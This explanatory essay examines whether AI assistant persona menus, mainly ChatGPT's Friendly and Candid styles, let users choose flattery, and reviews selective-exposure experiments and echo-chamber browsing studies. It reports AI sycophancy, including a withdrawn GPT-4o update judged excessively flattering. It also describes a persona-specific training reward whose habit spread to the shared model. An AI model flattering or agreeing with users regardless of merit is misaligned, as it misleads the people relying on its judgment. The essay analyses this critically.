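# Selectable AI assistant personas and selective exposure to comforting information

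## What a selectable persona is, and what would have to be true for people to sort towards flattery

A selectable persona is a setting in an AI assistant that changes how the assistant speaks, and possibly what it says. In OpenAI's ChatGPT, a short menu lets users keep the standard style or switch to another, such as Professional, Friendly or Candid. Research on media choice suggests that people lean towards information that agrees with them, though how strongly is disputed. This raises the concern that some people may use such a menu to get an assistant that tells them they are right.

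Suppose a user's friend cancels dinner an hour beforehand, for the third time this year. The user sends an angry message, hears nothing back, and wants to ask ChatGPT whether the message was out of line. Before asking, the user can set ChatGPT to Friendly, which OpenAI's help page describes as "warm and chatty", or to Candid, which "gives honest feedback with clear next steps".

Most people could guess which of the two they would rather hear from that evening, but it is harder to guess whether the two would give different answers. The same help page has sample replies to a similar question, from someone who has waited an hour for an answer to a message and wonders whether they are overthinking it. The Friendly reply opens with "Probably" and adds that this is no moral failing, while the Candid reply opens with "Probably, yeah" and adds that this is no criticism. Both then advise the user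 to leave it alone for a while. If that were typical, the choice of persona would matter little. But OpenAI picked the examples, and in this one the comforting answer is also the sensible one. In the quarrel it may not be, because the user may owe the friend an apology.

### How the menus came about

Anthropic offered presets for its assistant, Claude, before OpenAI had them. Its November 2024 announcement, *Tailor Claude's responses to your personal style*, listed Formal, Concise and Explanatory. A user who wants flattery has little reason to choose Concise.

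OpenAI's presets were about character from the start. In August 2025 the company launched GPT‑5 with four optional "personalities". Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT-5 just got 4 new personalities* described them as a dry-witted Cynic, an efficient Robot, a warm Listener and an enthusiastic Nerd. The launch post, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025), also discusses flattery, because earlier that year the company had withdrawn an update to an older model, GPT‑4o, that was "excessively flattering or agreeable". OpenAI reported that GPT‑5 cut the share of sycophantic replies from 14.5 per cent to under 6 per cent on prompts designed to draw out flattery, and that all four personalities met its internal standard. It gave no separate scores for the four, so a reader cannot tell whether Listener met the standard by as wide a margin as Cynic. It also conceded that reducing sycophancy can leave users less satisfied,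 which gives a company a commercial reason to tolerate it.

Three months later, with GPT‑5.1, OpenAI expanded the menu to eight options. It renamed Listener to Friendly, Robot to Efficient, Cynic to Cynical and Nerd to Nerdy, and added Professional, Candid and Quirky alongside Default. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑5.1* (2025), the new model was also warmer by default, so its manner also changed for people who never opened the menu.

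Engadget's *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are* reports that four settings were added to ChatGPT on 19 December 2025. Users can choose more, default or less for warmth, enthusiasm, headers and lists, and emoji. For TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new personality settings let you pick the vibe*, Graham Barlow told ChatGPT that Christmas was a few days away, first with friendliness, warmth and enthusiasm turned up, then in the Professional style with warmth and enthusiasm turned down. The first reply included a Christmas tree emoji and recommended having an extra biscuit. The second was more sober, but it still reassured a disorganised reader that they were "in very good company".

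By October 2026 the menu had shrunk slightly, with Nerdy removed. Komando (2026), in *These settings make ChatGPT stop sounding like a cheerleader*, lists Default, six other styles and the same four dials. Komando, a consumer technology writer, recommends Candid with every dial set to less, arguing that ChatGPT's standard answer to "is my plan any good?" opens with a compliment that makes people read the rest too kindly. So some people use the menu to avoid flattery, and any estimate of how many sort towards it must count them too.

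OpenAI's head of applications, Fidji Simo, gave the fullest explanation for offering a menu of personas in *Moving beyond one-size-fits-all*, an essay published on the day of the GPT‑5.1 release. More than 800 million people were using ChatGPT by then, and she argued that no single default could suit them all, because some wanted very direct and neutral replies and others wanted empathy. The company's research also suggested that many people prefer a few guided choices to an open-ended box.

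But Simo also wrote in the essay that most people need both directness and empathy, and want one assistant that adapts its tone to the subject, with more directness for a search and more empathy for health or relationships. By this account, a user who describes a quarrel with a friend should get empathy, though this is also where an honest "you were unfair" might do the most good. Simo wrote that an assistant that only "tells you what you want to hear" would not help anyone, and compared it to being able to edit her husband so that he always agreed with her. She described where to draw the line as one of the central questions inside OpenAI, but did not say where the company drew it.

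*GPT-5.1 Follows Custom Instructions and Glazes* argues that the essay's title had it backwards, because OpenAI was still offering one size for everyone, now with an adjustable personality. If that is right, the choice of persona is mostly cosmetic, and there is little danger of people using it to sort towards flattery.

### What a preset does to the model

A language model writes a reply by continuing a text that includes more than the user's message. The company puts its own instructions, called the system prompt, before that message, and users do not normally see them. Picking a preset adds a passage to those instructions. It does not change the model itself, which consists of billions of numbers set during training.

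OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) quotes one such passage, the instructions behind Nerdy, which begin "You are an unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor to a human". They also call for enthusiasm for truth and critical thinking, and for playful language that undercuts pretension. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT gets tone controls*, the dials probably work as an extension of custom instructions, the box where users write standing requests in their own words.

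OpenAI says that a preset changes style and tone but not the model's capabilities or safety rules. The mechanism doesn't guarantee that the content of an answer stays the same, because a request to sound playful and a request to point out mistakes are both just sentences in a prompt. OpenAI itself makes a promise about content when it says Candid will give "clear callouts of risks, gaps, and trade-offs". Friendly is also supposed to bring up trade-offs and likely outcomes, so its name alone doesn't mean it will tell users only what they want to hear. The sample replies on the help page show how a change in tone can also change the content. When asked whether one could teach a raccoon to use a tennis racket, Default begins "Technically… maybe" and Candid begins "Short answer: not really", so a reader who stopped after the first line would get a different answer from each.

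The personality setting applies to all chats at once, including old ones, so a user who picked Friendly for idle talk still has it on when they ask about a quarrel. But emails, résumés and code follow the user's specific request instead, and saved memories or custom instructions can override the preset. Komando warns that a forgotten request to "be encouraging" can weaken the Candid preset.

The claim that the model stays the same also needs a qualification, because a habit rewarded in one personality also appeared without that personality's prompt. OpenAI had trained the shared model to perform its personalities, and the reward for sounding Nerdy favoured metaphors about goblins and gremlins. In 76.2 per cent of the datasets that the company audited, this reward scored answers that mentioned the creatures above answers that didn't. Nerdy accounted for 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses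 but 66.7 per cent of its mentions of goblins. OpenAI found that as mentions rose during training under the Nerdy prompt, they rose by nearly the same proportion without it. The company retired Nerdy in March 2026.

The goblin habit is harmless, but it came from a reward meant for one preset and changed the model that everyone uses. A more troublesome habit could spread the same way. If the reward for a warm preset happened to favour agreeing with users, the model might also agree more with people who never chose that preset. This is speculation, because the goblin case shows only that a habit rewarded in one preset can spread beyond it.

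### What the other companies offer

Anthropic's *Styles are moving to skills* announces that the company is removing its menu of styles, ending Concise, Explanatory and Formal. A fourth style, Learning, remains available as a "skill", an add-on that users switch on themselves. Anyone who wants a particular tone can write it into their instructions for Claude.

Google also relies largely on instructions. In September 2026 it announced that Gemini users in programs such as Gmail and Slides could save their preferences for style and tone. Gemini also has "Gems", ready-made or user-built versions of the assistant with their own tone and expertise, which Coursera's *What Is Grok* includes in a comparison. Google may also add something closer to ChatGPT's adjustable settings. *Gemini could finally let you choose how friendly it sounds* (Pal, 2026) reported in July that Google was testing voice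 settings for energy, warmth, formality and speed.

Grok, the assistant from Elon Musk's company xAI, has the options Formal, Socratic, Concise and Custom, according to LatestLY's *Grok Web New Update*. It also has companions, animated characters with their own voices and personalities. Tom's Guide's *I tried Grok’s new companion feature* describes one of them, a red panda in a hoodie who tells bedtime stories and can switch to a "bad" version of himself.

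Of the four companies, OpenAI comes closest to offering the choice in the quarrel example, between a warm reply and a frank one. But a user can also type "take my side" into any assistant that accepts standing instructions. A menu makes that request easier and gives it a more respectable label.

### Some terms

Sycophancy is an assistant's tendency to agree with, affirm or flatter the user whether or not this is warranted. If a user's angry message was fair, telling them so is not sycophantic. An agreeable persona mostly affirms the user's views and choices, while a candid persona points out errors and weak reasoning even when this is unwelcome. Capitalized, "Candid" refers to OpenAI's product, which may or may not behave like a candid persona. Experimenters often add a neutral assistant for comparison, built to neither affirm nor challenge the user.

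Selective exposure means choosing information because it fits what one already believes or wants to hear. Congenial information agrees with a person's existing views, choices or self-image. Sorting happens when different kinds of people end up with different sources or assistants through their own choices. An echo chamber is an information environment in which a person meets almost only views like their own. These are easy to confuse, but they don't always occur together. Someone may mildly prefer congenial news and still see plenty of other news. And if everybody picked the same flattering assistant, there would be no sorting.

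Many of the experiments report their results as Cohen's d, which is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely individuals spread around the average):

d = (average of group A − average of group B) / standard deviation

Suppose people discuss a quarrel with an AI assistant and then rate how much they were in the right. Those who used an agreeable assistant average 5.5 out of 7, those who used a neutral one average 5.0, and the standard deviation is 1, so d is 0.5. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. If the scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.5 means that about 69 per cent of the first group score above the second group's average, compared with 50 per cent if the assistant made no difference. The figure is 58 per cent for a d of 0.2 and 79 per cent for a d of 0.8.

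### Four conditions

For people to sort themselves towards flattery, with consequences worth worrying about, four things must all be true:

1. The options differ in substance and not only in tone.
2. Many users change the setting.
3. Those who do choose agreement where candour would matter.
4. The choice changes what they believe or do.

Because all four conditions must hold, the share of users affected shrinks quickly. Suppose (these figures are invented too) that the options do differ in substance, that one user in ten changes the setting, that three in ten of those choose an agreeable persona for matters where candour is important, and that one in five of those then acts differently. That comes to 0.6 per cent of users, or 4.8 million out of 800 million. Whether that counts as "many" depends on the harm one has in mind, since it would mean a lot of unmended quarrels but is probably too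 few people to divide a society into echo chambers.

Researchers can test whether the options differ in substance by putting the same questions to one model under different personas. If Friendly and Candid both tell the user to apologise, the choice is between a gentle and a blunt version of the same advice. Tone might still matter, since a gentle hint is easier to ignore.

Data from deployed products can help show how many people change the setting, as can research on defaults (the settings users have if they change nothing). Komando's remark that "almost nobody I know" has touched the dials is only an anecdote. Counting menu clicks could also miss some users. OpenAI says that ChatGPT can offer to update a user's style preferences when it notices them asking for a certain tone, so a person can acquire a persona without opening the menu.

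The evidence on whether people choose agreement is the most plentiful, but much of it is indirect. Laboratory studies of information choice and records of real media use show how far people seek out articles, channels and websites that match their views, but these findings may not apply to an assistant that answers back. Experiments in which people choose between agreeable and candid assistants are more direct, but they still have to account for the gap between stated preference (what people say they want) and revealed preference (what they pick when given the choice). The user with the silent friend might sincerely say on a calm day that honest feedback is best, then pick Friendly an hour after the quarrel.

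Simply comparing people who use agreeable personas with people who do not would reveal little about how the choice affects them. If the first group were surer of themselves, that could be because self-assured people like such personas. Experiments that assign assistants at random remove this problem, but their participants did not choose their assistant, and people who would have chosen an agreeable one may respond to it more or less strongly than the average participant.

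## Laboratory studies of information choice: how strongly people prefer to be agreed with

Psychologists were studying whether people choose information that agrees with them long before chatbots had selectable personalities. Their experiments used articles, speeches and test results rather than chatbots, but they give a fair idea of how strong this preference is when the choice is simple, and of what makes people want information that disagrees with them.

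### Dissonance theory and its critics

The psychologist Festinger (1957) argued in *A Theory of Cognitive Dissonance* that people find it uncomfortable to hold beliefs that do not fit together, and that the discomfort drives them to act, much as hunger does. He called two beliefs dissonant if one of them, taken alone, implies the opposite of the other. Someone who thinks "I am a considerate friend" and "I sent a cruel message over a cancelled dinner" can deal with the dissonance by apologising, deciding that the message was fair, or finding somebody who will tell them it was. Festinger also expected people in this state to avoid information that would increase the dissonance. One of his examples was a smoker who avidly reads criticism of the research on smoking's harms and skips praise of it.

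According to the theory, how much people prefer agreement depends on whether they have already made a decision and how strong their dissonance is. Festinger expected people who haven't yet decided to search fairly impartially, because they have nothing to defend. He also thought a person with extreme dissonance might seek out challenging information, since enough of it would make them give up the weaker belief and end the discomfort. So a user should want a fair opinion of an angry message before sending it and support afterward, although one who already suspects they behaved badly may want to be told so.

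Festinger's evidence on what people choose to read was weak, and he himself called most of it "causally equivocal". A smoker who never reads about lung cancer may be avoiding the subject, or may just have friends and a newspaper that seldom mention it. Hart, Albarracín and colleagues (2009), in *Feeling Validated Versus Being Correct*, describe how the psychologists Jonathan Freedman and David Sears developed this problem into a general critique. In a 1965 review of 14 research reports, Freedman and Sears agreed that in daily life people mostly come across information that fits their views. But when experimenters let people choose freely, the results contradicted Festinger's theory as often as they supported it.

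Freedman and Sears called the everyday pattern "de facto" selective exposure. According to *Understanding dynamics of polarization via multiagent social simulation*, its causes include education, occupation and social connections, which bring people congenial information that they didn't choose for being congenial. In one of Freedman's experiments, participants overwhelmingly preferred the information that contradicted them (Hart and colleagues calculated a d of about −1.5). In *Selective Exposure to Information*, Sears and Freedman (1967) asked what the term meant and whether people have any psychological preference for supportive information.

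The same distinction applies to assistants. A user whose assistant flatters them by default has de facto exposure to flattery, which does not show whether they would choose it.

### The average effect, in choices per hundred people

In the standard experiment, participants first take a position, for example by giving a verdict in a mock trial, deciding whether to extend a store manager's contract, or reporting their view on abortion or whether they smoke. They then see titles or summaries of articles on the subject, typically two that support them and two that contradict them, and choose what to read. The researcher counts the choices on each side. In an early example (Adams, 1961), mothers said whether heredity or environment mattered more to a child's development, then chose between a speech for each side. Most chose the speech that agreed with them.

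Hart and colleagues pooled 67 reports of research on information choice, covering 91 studies, 300 separate groups and just under 8,000 people. The average preference for congenial information was d = 0.36 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.34 to 0.39). A second method, which allows the true effect to differ between studies, gave 0.38 (0.32 to 0.44).

To turn choices into d, they divided the natural logarithm of the odds by 1.81. Running the formula backwards gives:

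odds = e^(1.81 × 0.36) ≈ 1.92

share choosing the congenial item = 1.92 / (1 + 1.92) ≈ 66 per cent

If 100 people had each taken a side and could read one of two articles, the average bias would lead about 66 to pick the article that agrees with them and 34 to pick the other. Without any bias, the split would be 50–50, so the preference changes roughly 16 choices in 100. Albarracín, who co-wrote the meta-analysis, told the Illinois News Bureau it was good news that people will seek out the other side about one time in three.

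A one-off choice in a laboratory doesn't show whether the same 66 people would choose agreement again the next day. The average could mean that everybody picks agreement two times out of three, in which case nobody's information would be very one-sided. It could also mean that two-thirds of people pick agreement every time, in which case those people would see only views they already hold.

The figure itself may also be too high. *Forecasting Replication Study Results from Meta-Analyses* (2026) describes how Kvarven and colleagues compared meta-analyses on 15 psychology topics with preregistered replications run in several laboratories. On average, the meta-analyses gave effects nearly three times as large as the replications did, probably because striking results are easier to publish. If the selective exposure estimate were inflated by the same factor, the true d would be about 0.12, and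 only 55 people in 100 would pick the congenial article.

Hart and colleagues looked for the lopsided scatter of results that publication bias tends to produce and found none. They also found a larger effect in dissertations and theses (d = 1.00), the opposite of what one would expect if journals had favoured positive results. However, that figure comes from seven groups, four of them from a single master's thesis. Other unpublished documents averaged 0.28.

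The estimate could also be too low. Eighty-four per cent of the groups consisted of university students, and the 13 groups of other or mixed participants averaged 0.66, or about 77 choices in 100. Hart and colleagues suggest that older people may have firmer views and more practice at protecting them.

The wide variation in results is a bigger problem for applying the average to a new setting. They range from −1.50 to 3.32, and about 78 per cent of the variation is not due to chance. Results were mixed even for Festinger's smokers. Feather (1963) found almost no preference among them (0.06), while four studies by Brock and Balloun (1967) found large preferences, between 0.74 and 1.21.

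### What strengthens, weakens and reverses the preference

Hart and colleagues attribute much of this variation to two motives. Defence motivation is the desire to protect what one already thinks or has done, and accuracy motivation is the desire to get things right. The table gives some of their averages, with each d converted into choices per hundred by the formula above.

| Circumstances | d | Congenial choices per 100 |
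|---|---|---|
| All groups | 0.36 | 66 |
| The issue touches enduring values (abortion, raising children) | 0.51 | 72 |
| The issue does not | 0.24 | 61 |
| Closed-minded participants | 0.69 | 78 |
| Open-minded participants | 0.11 | 55 |
| Low confidence in one's own position | 0.45 | 69 |
| High confidence | 0.23 | 60 |
| Participants have just had support for their position | 0.16 | 57 |
| The articles come from inexpert sources | 0.00 | 50 |
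| The congenial article is more useful | 0.54 | 73 |
| Both are equally useful | 0.38 | 67 |
| The uncongenial article is more useful | −0.39 | 33 |

Confident people are more willing to hear the other side because they expect to win the argument and have little to fear from it, while insecure people want support for their views. In Micucci (1972), one of the studies in the meta-analysis, people with low self-esteem strongly preferred agreement (1.04), and those with high self-esteem slightly preferred disagreement (−0.30).

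Mood seems to have a similar effect. In two experiments, Jonas, Graupmann and Frey (2006) put people in a good or bad mood after they had made a decision. Those in a bad mood strongly preferred supportive information, with effects of 0.85 and 0.89, compared with −0.01 and 0.26 for those in a good mood. By the same conversion, these effects correspond to 82 or 83 congenial choices in 100, compared with 50 or 62. A person who turns to ChatGPT an hour after a quarrel is probably in a bad mood, so the overall average may understate how often they would choose congenial information.

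Usefulness made the largest difference, as an experiment by Canon in 1964 showed most clearly. Some participants expected to debate the issue and so needed to know the other side's arguments, while others expected only to write in defence of their own view. Confident participants who expected a debate preferred the uncongenial articles (−0.55), while unconfident participants who only had to defend their view strongly preferred the congenial ones (1.14). When Freedman repeated the experiment the following year, usefulness mattered again but confidence did not. Participants who expected a debate leaned towards the uncongenial articles whether or not they were confident (−0.27 and −0.29).

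The evidence for this reversal is limited. It comes from 11 groups in five reports, and only seven of the 11 preferred the uncongenial item. Nearly all of those participants wanted it for a debate, to write for the side they opposed, or to make a good impression. These goals differ from wanting to find out whether one is wrong, since a debater who reads the opposing case in order to rebut it is still defending a position.

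Comparing issues with and without personal stakes tests more directly whether people want the truth when it matters to them. Hart and colleagues expected less bias on issues with real consequences for the participant, but found no reliable difference (0.39 with such consequences, 0.35 without). One of their methods showed more bias when the stakes were higher, though this difference disappeared once they controlled for how closely the issue related to people's values.

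Individual studies have found opposite preferences. In Lowe and Steiner (1968), participants chose a potential date, and those who would have to go on the date tended to prefer unfavourable information about their choice (−0.44 and −0.53). But in a study of gift choices by Jonas, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2005), people deciding for themselves very strongly preferred supportive information (2.24).

Festinger's prediction about timing has more support. In *Preference-driven biases in decision makers' information search and evaluation*, Chaxel, Russo and Kerimi (2013) ran three studies of consumer choices and found no bias in what people looked up before they chose, whether the product was cheap or expensive, a pleasure or a necessity. Someone may be happy with candour when asking an assistant which laptop to buy, but not when asking whether they bought the right one.

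Jonas, Schulz-Hardt and colleagues (2001), in *Confirmation Bias in Sequential Information Search After Preliminary Decisions*, compared people who saw all the available items at once with people who got them one at a time, reading each before choosing the next. In the first experiment, the effect size for preferring congenial items was 0.40 when people saw everything at once and 1.25 when they got items one at a time, or about 67 and 91 congenial choices in 100. This matters for assistants because a conversation also delivers information one piece at a time. In a later experiment, however, the gap disappeared when participants had been led to focus on the information.

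People's preference for agreement also varied with the number of options. Fischer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2008) offered people either two pieces of information or ten. In their first study, people with two leaned towards the one they disagreed with (−0.39), while people with ten leaned towards information they agreed with (0.46). How people choose between one friendly and one candid assistant may therefore not predict how they choose from a menu of seven or eight. But the comparison is loose, because a participant can read several articles, while a ChatGPT user has one personality at a time.

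### Seeking agreement and avoiding challenge

Festinger treated seeking consonant information and avoiding dissonant information as two sides of one process, and the standard experiment can't separate them. A person who chooses the consonant article from a pair may have wanted to read it or may have been avoiding the other. Real news readers seem to be modestly attracted to stories they agree with and only slightly put off by those they disagree with. They don't generally abandon a story that challenges them once they have opened it.

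A user who seeks agreement has to choose a persona like Friendly in the assistant's settings, while a user who only wants to avoid criticism can keep the default, as long as it isn't too critical. Counting the people who switch to a warm persona would therefore miss the second group. It would also wrongly count some people as seeking agreement, because a user can want both a warm voice and honest advice.

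Economists isolate avoidance by measuring how much money people will give up to avoid information. In the simplest economic models, free information can't make a person worse off, because they can always ignore it. So if someone pays to avoid reading something, the belief they are protecting must be worth something to them apart from any decision it helps them make.

*Selective exposure bias predicts views on diversity over time* reports a test of this kind, adapted from Frimer and colleagues. Participants first said whether Spain should do more to help refugees from North Africa. They could then read eight arguments against their own position and enter a draw for 10 euros, or read eight arguments for it and enter a draw for 7 euros. Both options involved answering questions about the arguments, so laziness alone would not favour either. Participants who chose the 7-euro draw therefore accepted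 a smaller possible prize in order to read arguments they agreed with.

Participants were not paying much, however. The expected cost was three euros multiplied by the chance of winning, so at odds of one in a hundred it would be three cents. The test can show that somebody prefers agreement, but a preference that costs so little might disappear if being wrong could lose them a job or a friendship.

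In the quarrel, the user loses nothing at the time by asking for a flattering answer, and if the answer is wrong, the friend bears part of the harm. If a flattering answer about a tax return is wrong, the user alone pays the penalty. On the economic account, people are more likely to choose flattering answers when someone else bears the harm from a mistake.

### Whether the laboratory exaggerates

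Participants in the standard experiment can choose which side to read, but they have to read about abortion or the store manager. At home they could watch football instead. If the people with the weakest views are the ones who would rather watch football, an experiment that makes them choose between two political articles counts choices they would never have made otherwise. The bias it measures might be real but have little effect on what people see.

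*Investigating the impact of narrativity on the congeniality bias*, a study of what people choose to read about migration, has the same weakness and notes that offering only items for and against a view, with no unrelated content, may heighten selective exposure. Guo, Chen and Lu (2024), in *Better Informed or Stay Naïve?*, treat the choice between entertainment and hard news as a separate kind of selectivity from the choice between like-minded and opposing news. Web-tracking records are a better guide to how much the second kind of selectivity matters in practice, because they show what people open when nobody has drawn up the options.

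Choices among news stories can overstate how strongly people prefer to be agreed with if they don't have to read the stories. In *Expressive News Preferences*, Noh (2026) asked 1,280 Americans to select headlines about gun control. Those who did not expect to read the full articles picked significantly more headlines that matched their views than those who did. Noh's explanation is that choosing a headline can express an identity, which takes no effort if there is no article to read. The same could happen in a survey that asks people which assistant they would like without making them use it.

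This matters for interpreting studies of news labels, which find strong stated preferences. In *Can AI-Attributed News Challenge Partisan News Selection?*, Zoizner, Matthes and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment with 2,011 Americans that randomly varied features of news items, including whether the source was like-minded, opposed or an AI. People strongly preferred like-minded sources on both polarising and non-polarising issues. They trusted news attributed to AI as little as news from the other side, and were as unwilling to read it. Persona names such as Friendly and Candid are also labels, and may attract or repel people before they have seen an answer. But the willingness to read that people report may not match what they actually read, for the reason Noh gives.

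An audience can also change what people choose. In five experiments with 3,598 people, Moore, Dorison and Minson (2023) found that choosing one-sided political information can win observers' approval, but only in some circumstances (*The contingent reputational benefits of selective exposure to partisan information*). Hart and colleagues found a weaker bias when people's views and choices were not anonymous (0.32, compared with 0.45 when they were anonymous), perhaps because participants wanted to look fair-minded. The difference disappeared after the researchers accounted for the other influences, and Noh found no significant effect of an imagined audience. The privacy of a chat might therefore make people somewhat more willing to ask for flattery, but this evidence is too weak to rely on.

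These experiments used articles, which can't reply to the reader as an assistant can. *Online interaction turns the congeniality bias into an uncongeniality bias* (Buder, 2023) reports three experiments in which 320 German students could reply to comments in a discussion forum. The more a comment conflicted with their own attitude, the more likely they were to reply, especially when the forum as a whole was friendly to their views. Perhaps some users would enjoy a candid assistant because it gives them something to argue with. However, replying to a stranger's opinion on a public question is less threatening to the ego than asking for an opinion of one's own conduct.

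### What this predicts for assistants

If these findings carry over, people should want an agreeable persona most when they ask about themselves, particularly about something they have already done. The support for this is somewhat indirect. Hart and colleagues' category for personal development, health and other matters related to the self averaged 0.36, the same as the overall figure, so a personal topic alone does not raise the preference. The preference is stronger when people are committed to a past choice, lack confidence or are in a bad mood, and a quarrel with a friend can easily involve all three.

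The results are also less consistent when the threat to self-image is severe. Frey (1981), another study in the meta-analysis, gave people false IQ scores that were 7, 15, 25 or 33 points below what they had predicted for themselves, then let them choose information about the source of the score. When the information was free, people who had fallen 15 points short strongly preferred the congenial kind (0.78), but those who had fallen 25 or 33 points short slightly preferred the uncongenial kind (−0.25 and −0.18). This reversal looks like Festinger's prediction about extreme dissonance, but when the information had a cost, both groups still preferred the congenial kind (0.64 and 0.62).

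People may also want comfort more than agreement. In *When freedom of choice leads to bias*, people told of a threat to their health tended to select reassuring information, and their need for reassurance may have overridden their wish to defend an opinion they already held. The paper presents its conclusions as tentative. If they are right, someone who fears that a mole is cancerous might choose an assistant that kindly contradicts them over one that confirms their fear.

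Judging by the moderators, users should want less agreement on tasks where errors harm them, but high stakes alone are probably not enough to reduce this demand. A programmer whose code won't run has an immediate use for an assistant that finds the bug, and praise doesn't help. A founder asking about a business plan may have far more to lose, but the plan might not fail for two years, and the founder has already put savings into it and told the family. The laboratory results suggest that the founder is more likely than the programmer to prefer encouragement, although candour would be more valuable to the founder.

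With one ChatGPT personality for every chat, someone who wants candour about a budget and comfort about a friend would have to switch back and forth or accept the wrong personality for one of them.

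## Records of real media use: the dispute over echo chambers

In laboratory studies, about two in three people pick the article that agrees with them. To see what people choose in daily life, and whether the internet puts them in echo chambers, researchers have asked thousands of volunteers to install software that records which pages they open. They still disagree about echo chambers, but less about the underlying facts.

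### What Sunstein and Pariser feared

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein predicted that people with an almost unlimited choice of news would pick whatever matched their opinions and end up in echo chambers. The activist Eli Pariser worried more about software, and argued in his 2011 book *The Filter Bubble* that search engines and social networks learn what a person likes and supply more of it, so people could stop seeing opposing views without deciding to.

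A persona menu is closer to what Sunstein described, because the user chooses the persona. Pariser's filter bubble is a closer match for an assistant that notices a user's taste and offers to adjust its style, as ChatGPT can.

The idea spread well beyond universities. The review chapter *Social Media, Echo Chambers, and Political Polarization* quotes Barack Obama blaming bubbles for part of America's polarisation, then reports that people on social media interact with people on the other political side more often than most observers believe.

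### How much news diets overlap

Flaxman, Goel and Rao (2016), in *Filter Bubbles, Echo Chambers, and Online News Consumption*, used three months of browsing records from 1.2 million Americans who had the Bing Toolbar installed in 2013. Only 14 per cent had read at least ten substantive news articles in that time, and only 4 per cent had also read two opinion pieces. The main results cover this last group of about 50,000 people.

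They scored each outlet by the estimated share of its readers who had voted Republican, which was 0.31 for the New York Times and 0.59 for Fox News. A reader's score was the typical score of the outlets they read, and segregation was the typical distance between two readers, a and b, picked at random:

segregation = √(average of (a − b)²) = √2 × standard deviation of readers' scores

The result was 0.11, about the distance between ABC News and Fox News. Two-thirds of readers fell between 0.41 and 0.54, so most were fairly close to the centre.

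In the same records, however, individuals read very narrowly. Seventy-eight per cent got most of their news from a single publication, and readers away from the political centre took less than 5 per cent of their partisan articles from the other side. Flaxman and colleagues concluded that "nearly all" of these readers were in echo chambers, though mostly mild ones built around mainstream outlets. People usually went straight to a favourite site, so the algorithms Pariser described were not the main cause. Readers who arrived through social media or search engines were further apart politically on average, but also saw somewhat more from the other side.

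Andrew Guess's *(Almost) Everything in Moderation* (2021) compares the whole news diets of Democrats and Republicans. It plots a curve for each party showing how its members' diets are spread from left to right, and measures overlap as the area that lies under both curves. Guess found an overlap of nearly 65 per cent in 2015 and roughly 50 per cent in 2016. Most people had fairly moderate diets, while a small group of partisans produced a disproportionate share of the traffic to slanted sites.

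In *Media Measurement Matters*, Wittenberg, Baum and colleagues compared what people say they prefer with what they read. In 2018 they asked 3,513 Americans to choose between Fox News, the liberal channel MSNBC and the Food Network, and almost all of them also shared a month of browsing records. The news visits of those who preferred Fox and those who preferred MSNBC overlapped by 64 per cent.

Later in the same survey, some participants could pick a source to read, and the vast majority picked the one they had said they preferred. Their browsing matched their answers much less closely. Among people with the most conservative news diets, for instance, only 64 per cent had named Fox. People can therefore be consistent within a survey and still behave differently at home. This is a reason for caution about experiments in which people choose an assistant and are then observed using it for ten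 minutes.

### Evidence of stronger sorting

In *Partisan selective exposure in online news consumption*, Peterson, Goel and Iyengar tracked 1,076 Americans during the 2016 presidential campaign. They used the isolation index, which is 0 if both parties' supporters visit the same outlets in the same proportions and 1 if they share none. On average, Republicans visited sites with a 55 per cent Republican audience and Democrats visited sites with a 34 per cent Republican audience, giving an index of 0.21, compared with 0.07 in 2009. The 2016 index for stories about the election was 0.33.

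Peterson and colleagues call the overall level modest, and 0.21 does look small on a scale from 0 to 1. But suppose there were only two outlets and equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans, and everyone picked the congenial outlet with probability p. The index would then be:

isolation = (2p − 1)²

The laboratory average of 66 congenial choices in 100 would give an index of only 0.10. An index of 0.21 would require about 73 congenial choices in 100, and 0.33 would require about 79. The comparison is rough, because real readers have hundreds of outlets and choose them for many reasons besides agreement. Still, a "modest" index is compatible with a preference at least as strong as the one in the laboratory.

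Tyler, Grimmer and Iyengar, in *Partisan Enclaves and Information Bazaars* (2022), argue that even the overlap in news diets is misleading. They followed about a thousand Americans for 99 days of the same campaign and found that most of the overlap came from Yahoo, MSN and AOL, portals that people visit for email, games or celebrity gossip. Away from the portals, Democrats almost never visited the partisan sites that Republicans favoured, and vice versa. Each side also read more when the news was bad for its opponents. After the FBI reopened its investigation of Hillary Clinton, Republicans' visits to political news rose to about two standard deviations above the expected level.

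However, portals may not explain all of the overlap. Wittenberg and colleagues excluded MSN and AOL from their 64 per cent figure, and including the two portals made people look only marginally less polarised.

Another reason for low estimates is that news sites also carry non-political content, such as weather forecasts, which conservatives have little reason to avoid on a liberal newspaper's site. Mangold, Schoch and Stier (2024), in *Ideological self-selection in online news exposure*, separated political articles from other content in the browsing records of 7,775 people in France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Britain and the United States. They found more ideological sorting for political news in all six countries, and more still when they counted only visits of at least two minutes. By that count, the American isolation index approached 0.3, which segregation researchers have traditionally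 taken as a sign of enclaves. Many American conservatives relied heavily on Fox News or sites further to the right.

Television may add to the sorting. Muise, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying partisan news diets in Web and TV audiences*, note that the online studies omit the larger television audience. They found that about 17 per cent of Americans had politically segregated news diets on television, compared with about 4 per cent online.

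### What Americans saw on Facebook in 2020

For research on the 2020 election, Meta gave academics access to Facebook data and agreed that it could not block publication. In *Asymmetric ideological segregation in exposure to political news on Facebook*, González-Bailón, Lazer and colleagues (2023) analysed aggregated data on 208 million American users. They compared the political news that could have appeared in users' feeds, the news that did appear, and the news that users clicked on, liked or shared. Ideological segregation was already high in the news that could have appeared, and it rose at each step. A sizeable set of news sources also had an almost entirely conservative audience, with no liberal equivalent.

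The level of segregation depends heavily on whether researchers compare websites or individual stories. If liberals share a newspaper's editorials and conservatives share its crime reports, the newspaper appears to have a mixed audience even though the two groups have read none of the same stories. Solomon Messing's *Disaggregating 'Ideological Segregation'* argues that website-level figures understate the divide for this reason, and calls the difference in the Facebook data "huge".

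Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, looked at everything in the feed, including holiday photographs. The median user got 50.4 per cent of it from friends, pages and groups that shared their politics, and 14.7 per cent from those on the other side. The rest came from sources without a clear leaning. About one user in five, or about 48 million of the 231 million people who used Facebook each month in the United States, got more than 75 per cent from like-minded sources. Political content made up only 6.9 per cent of what the median user saw.

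### What happens when the diet changes

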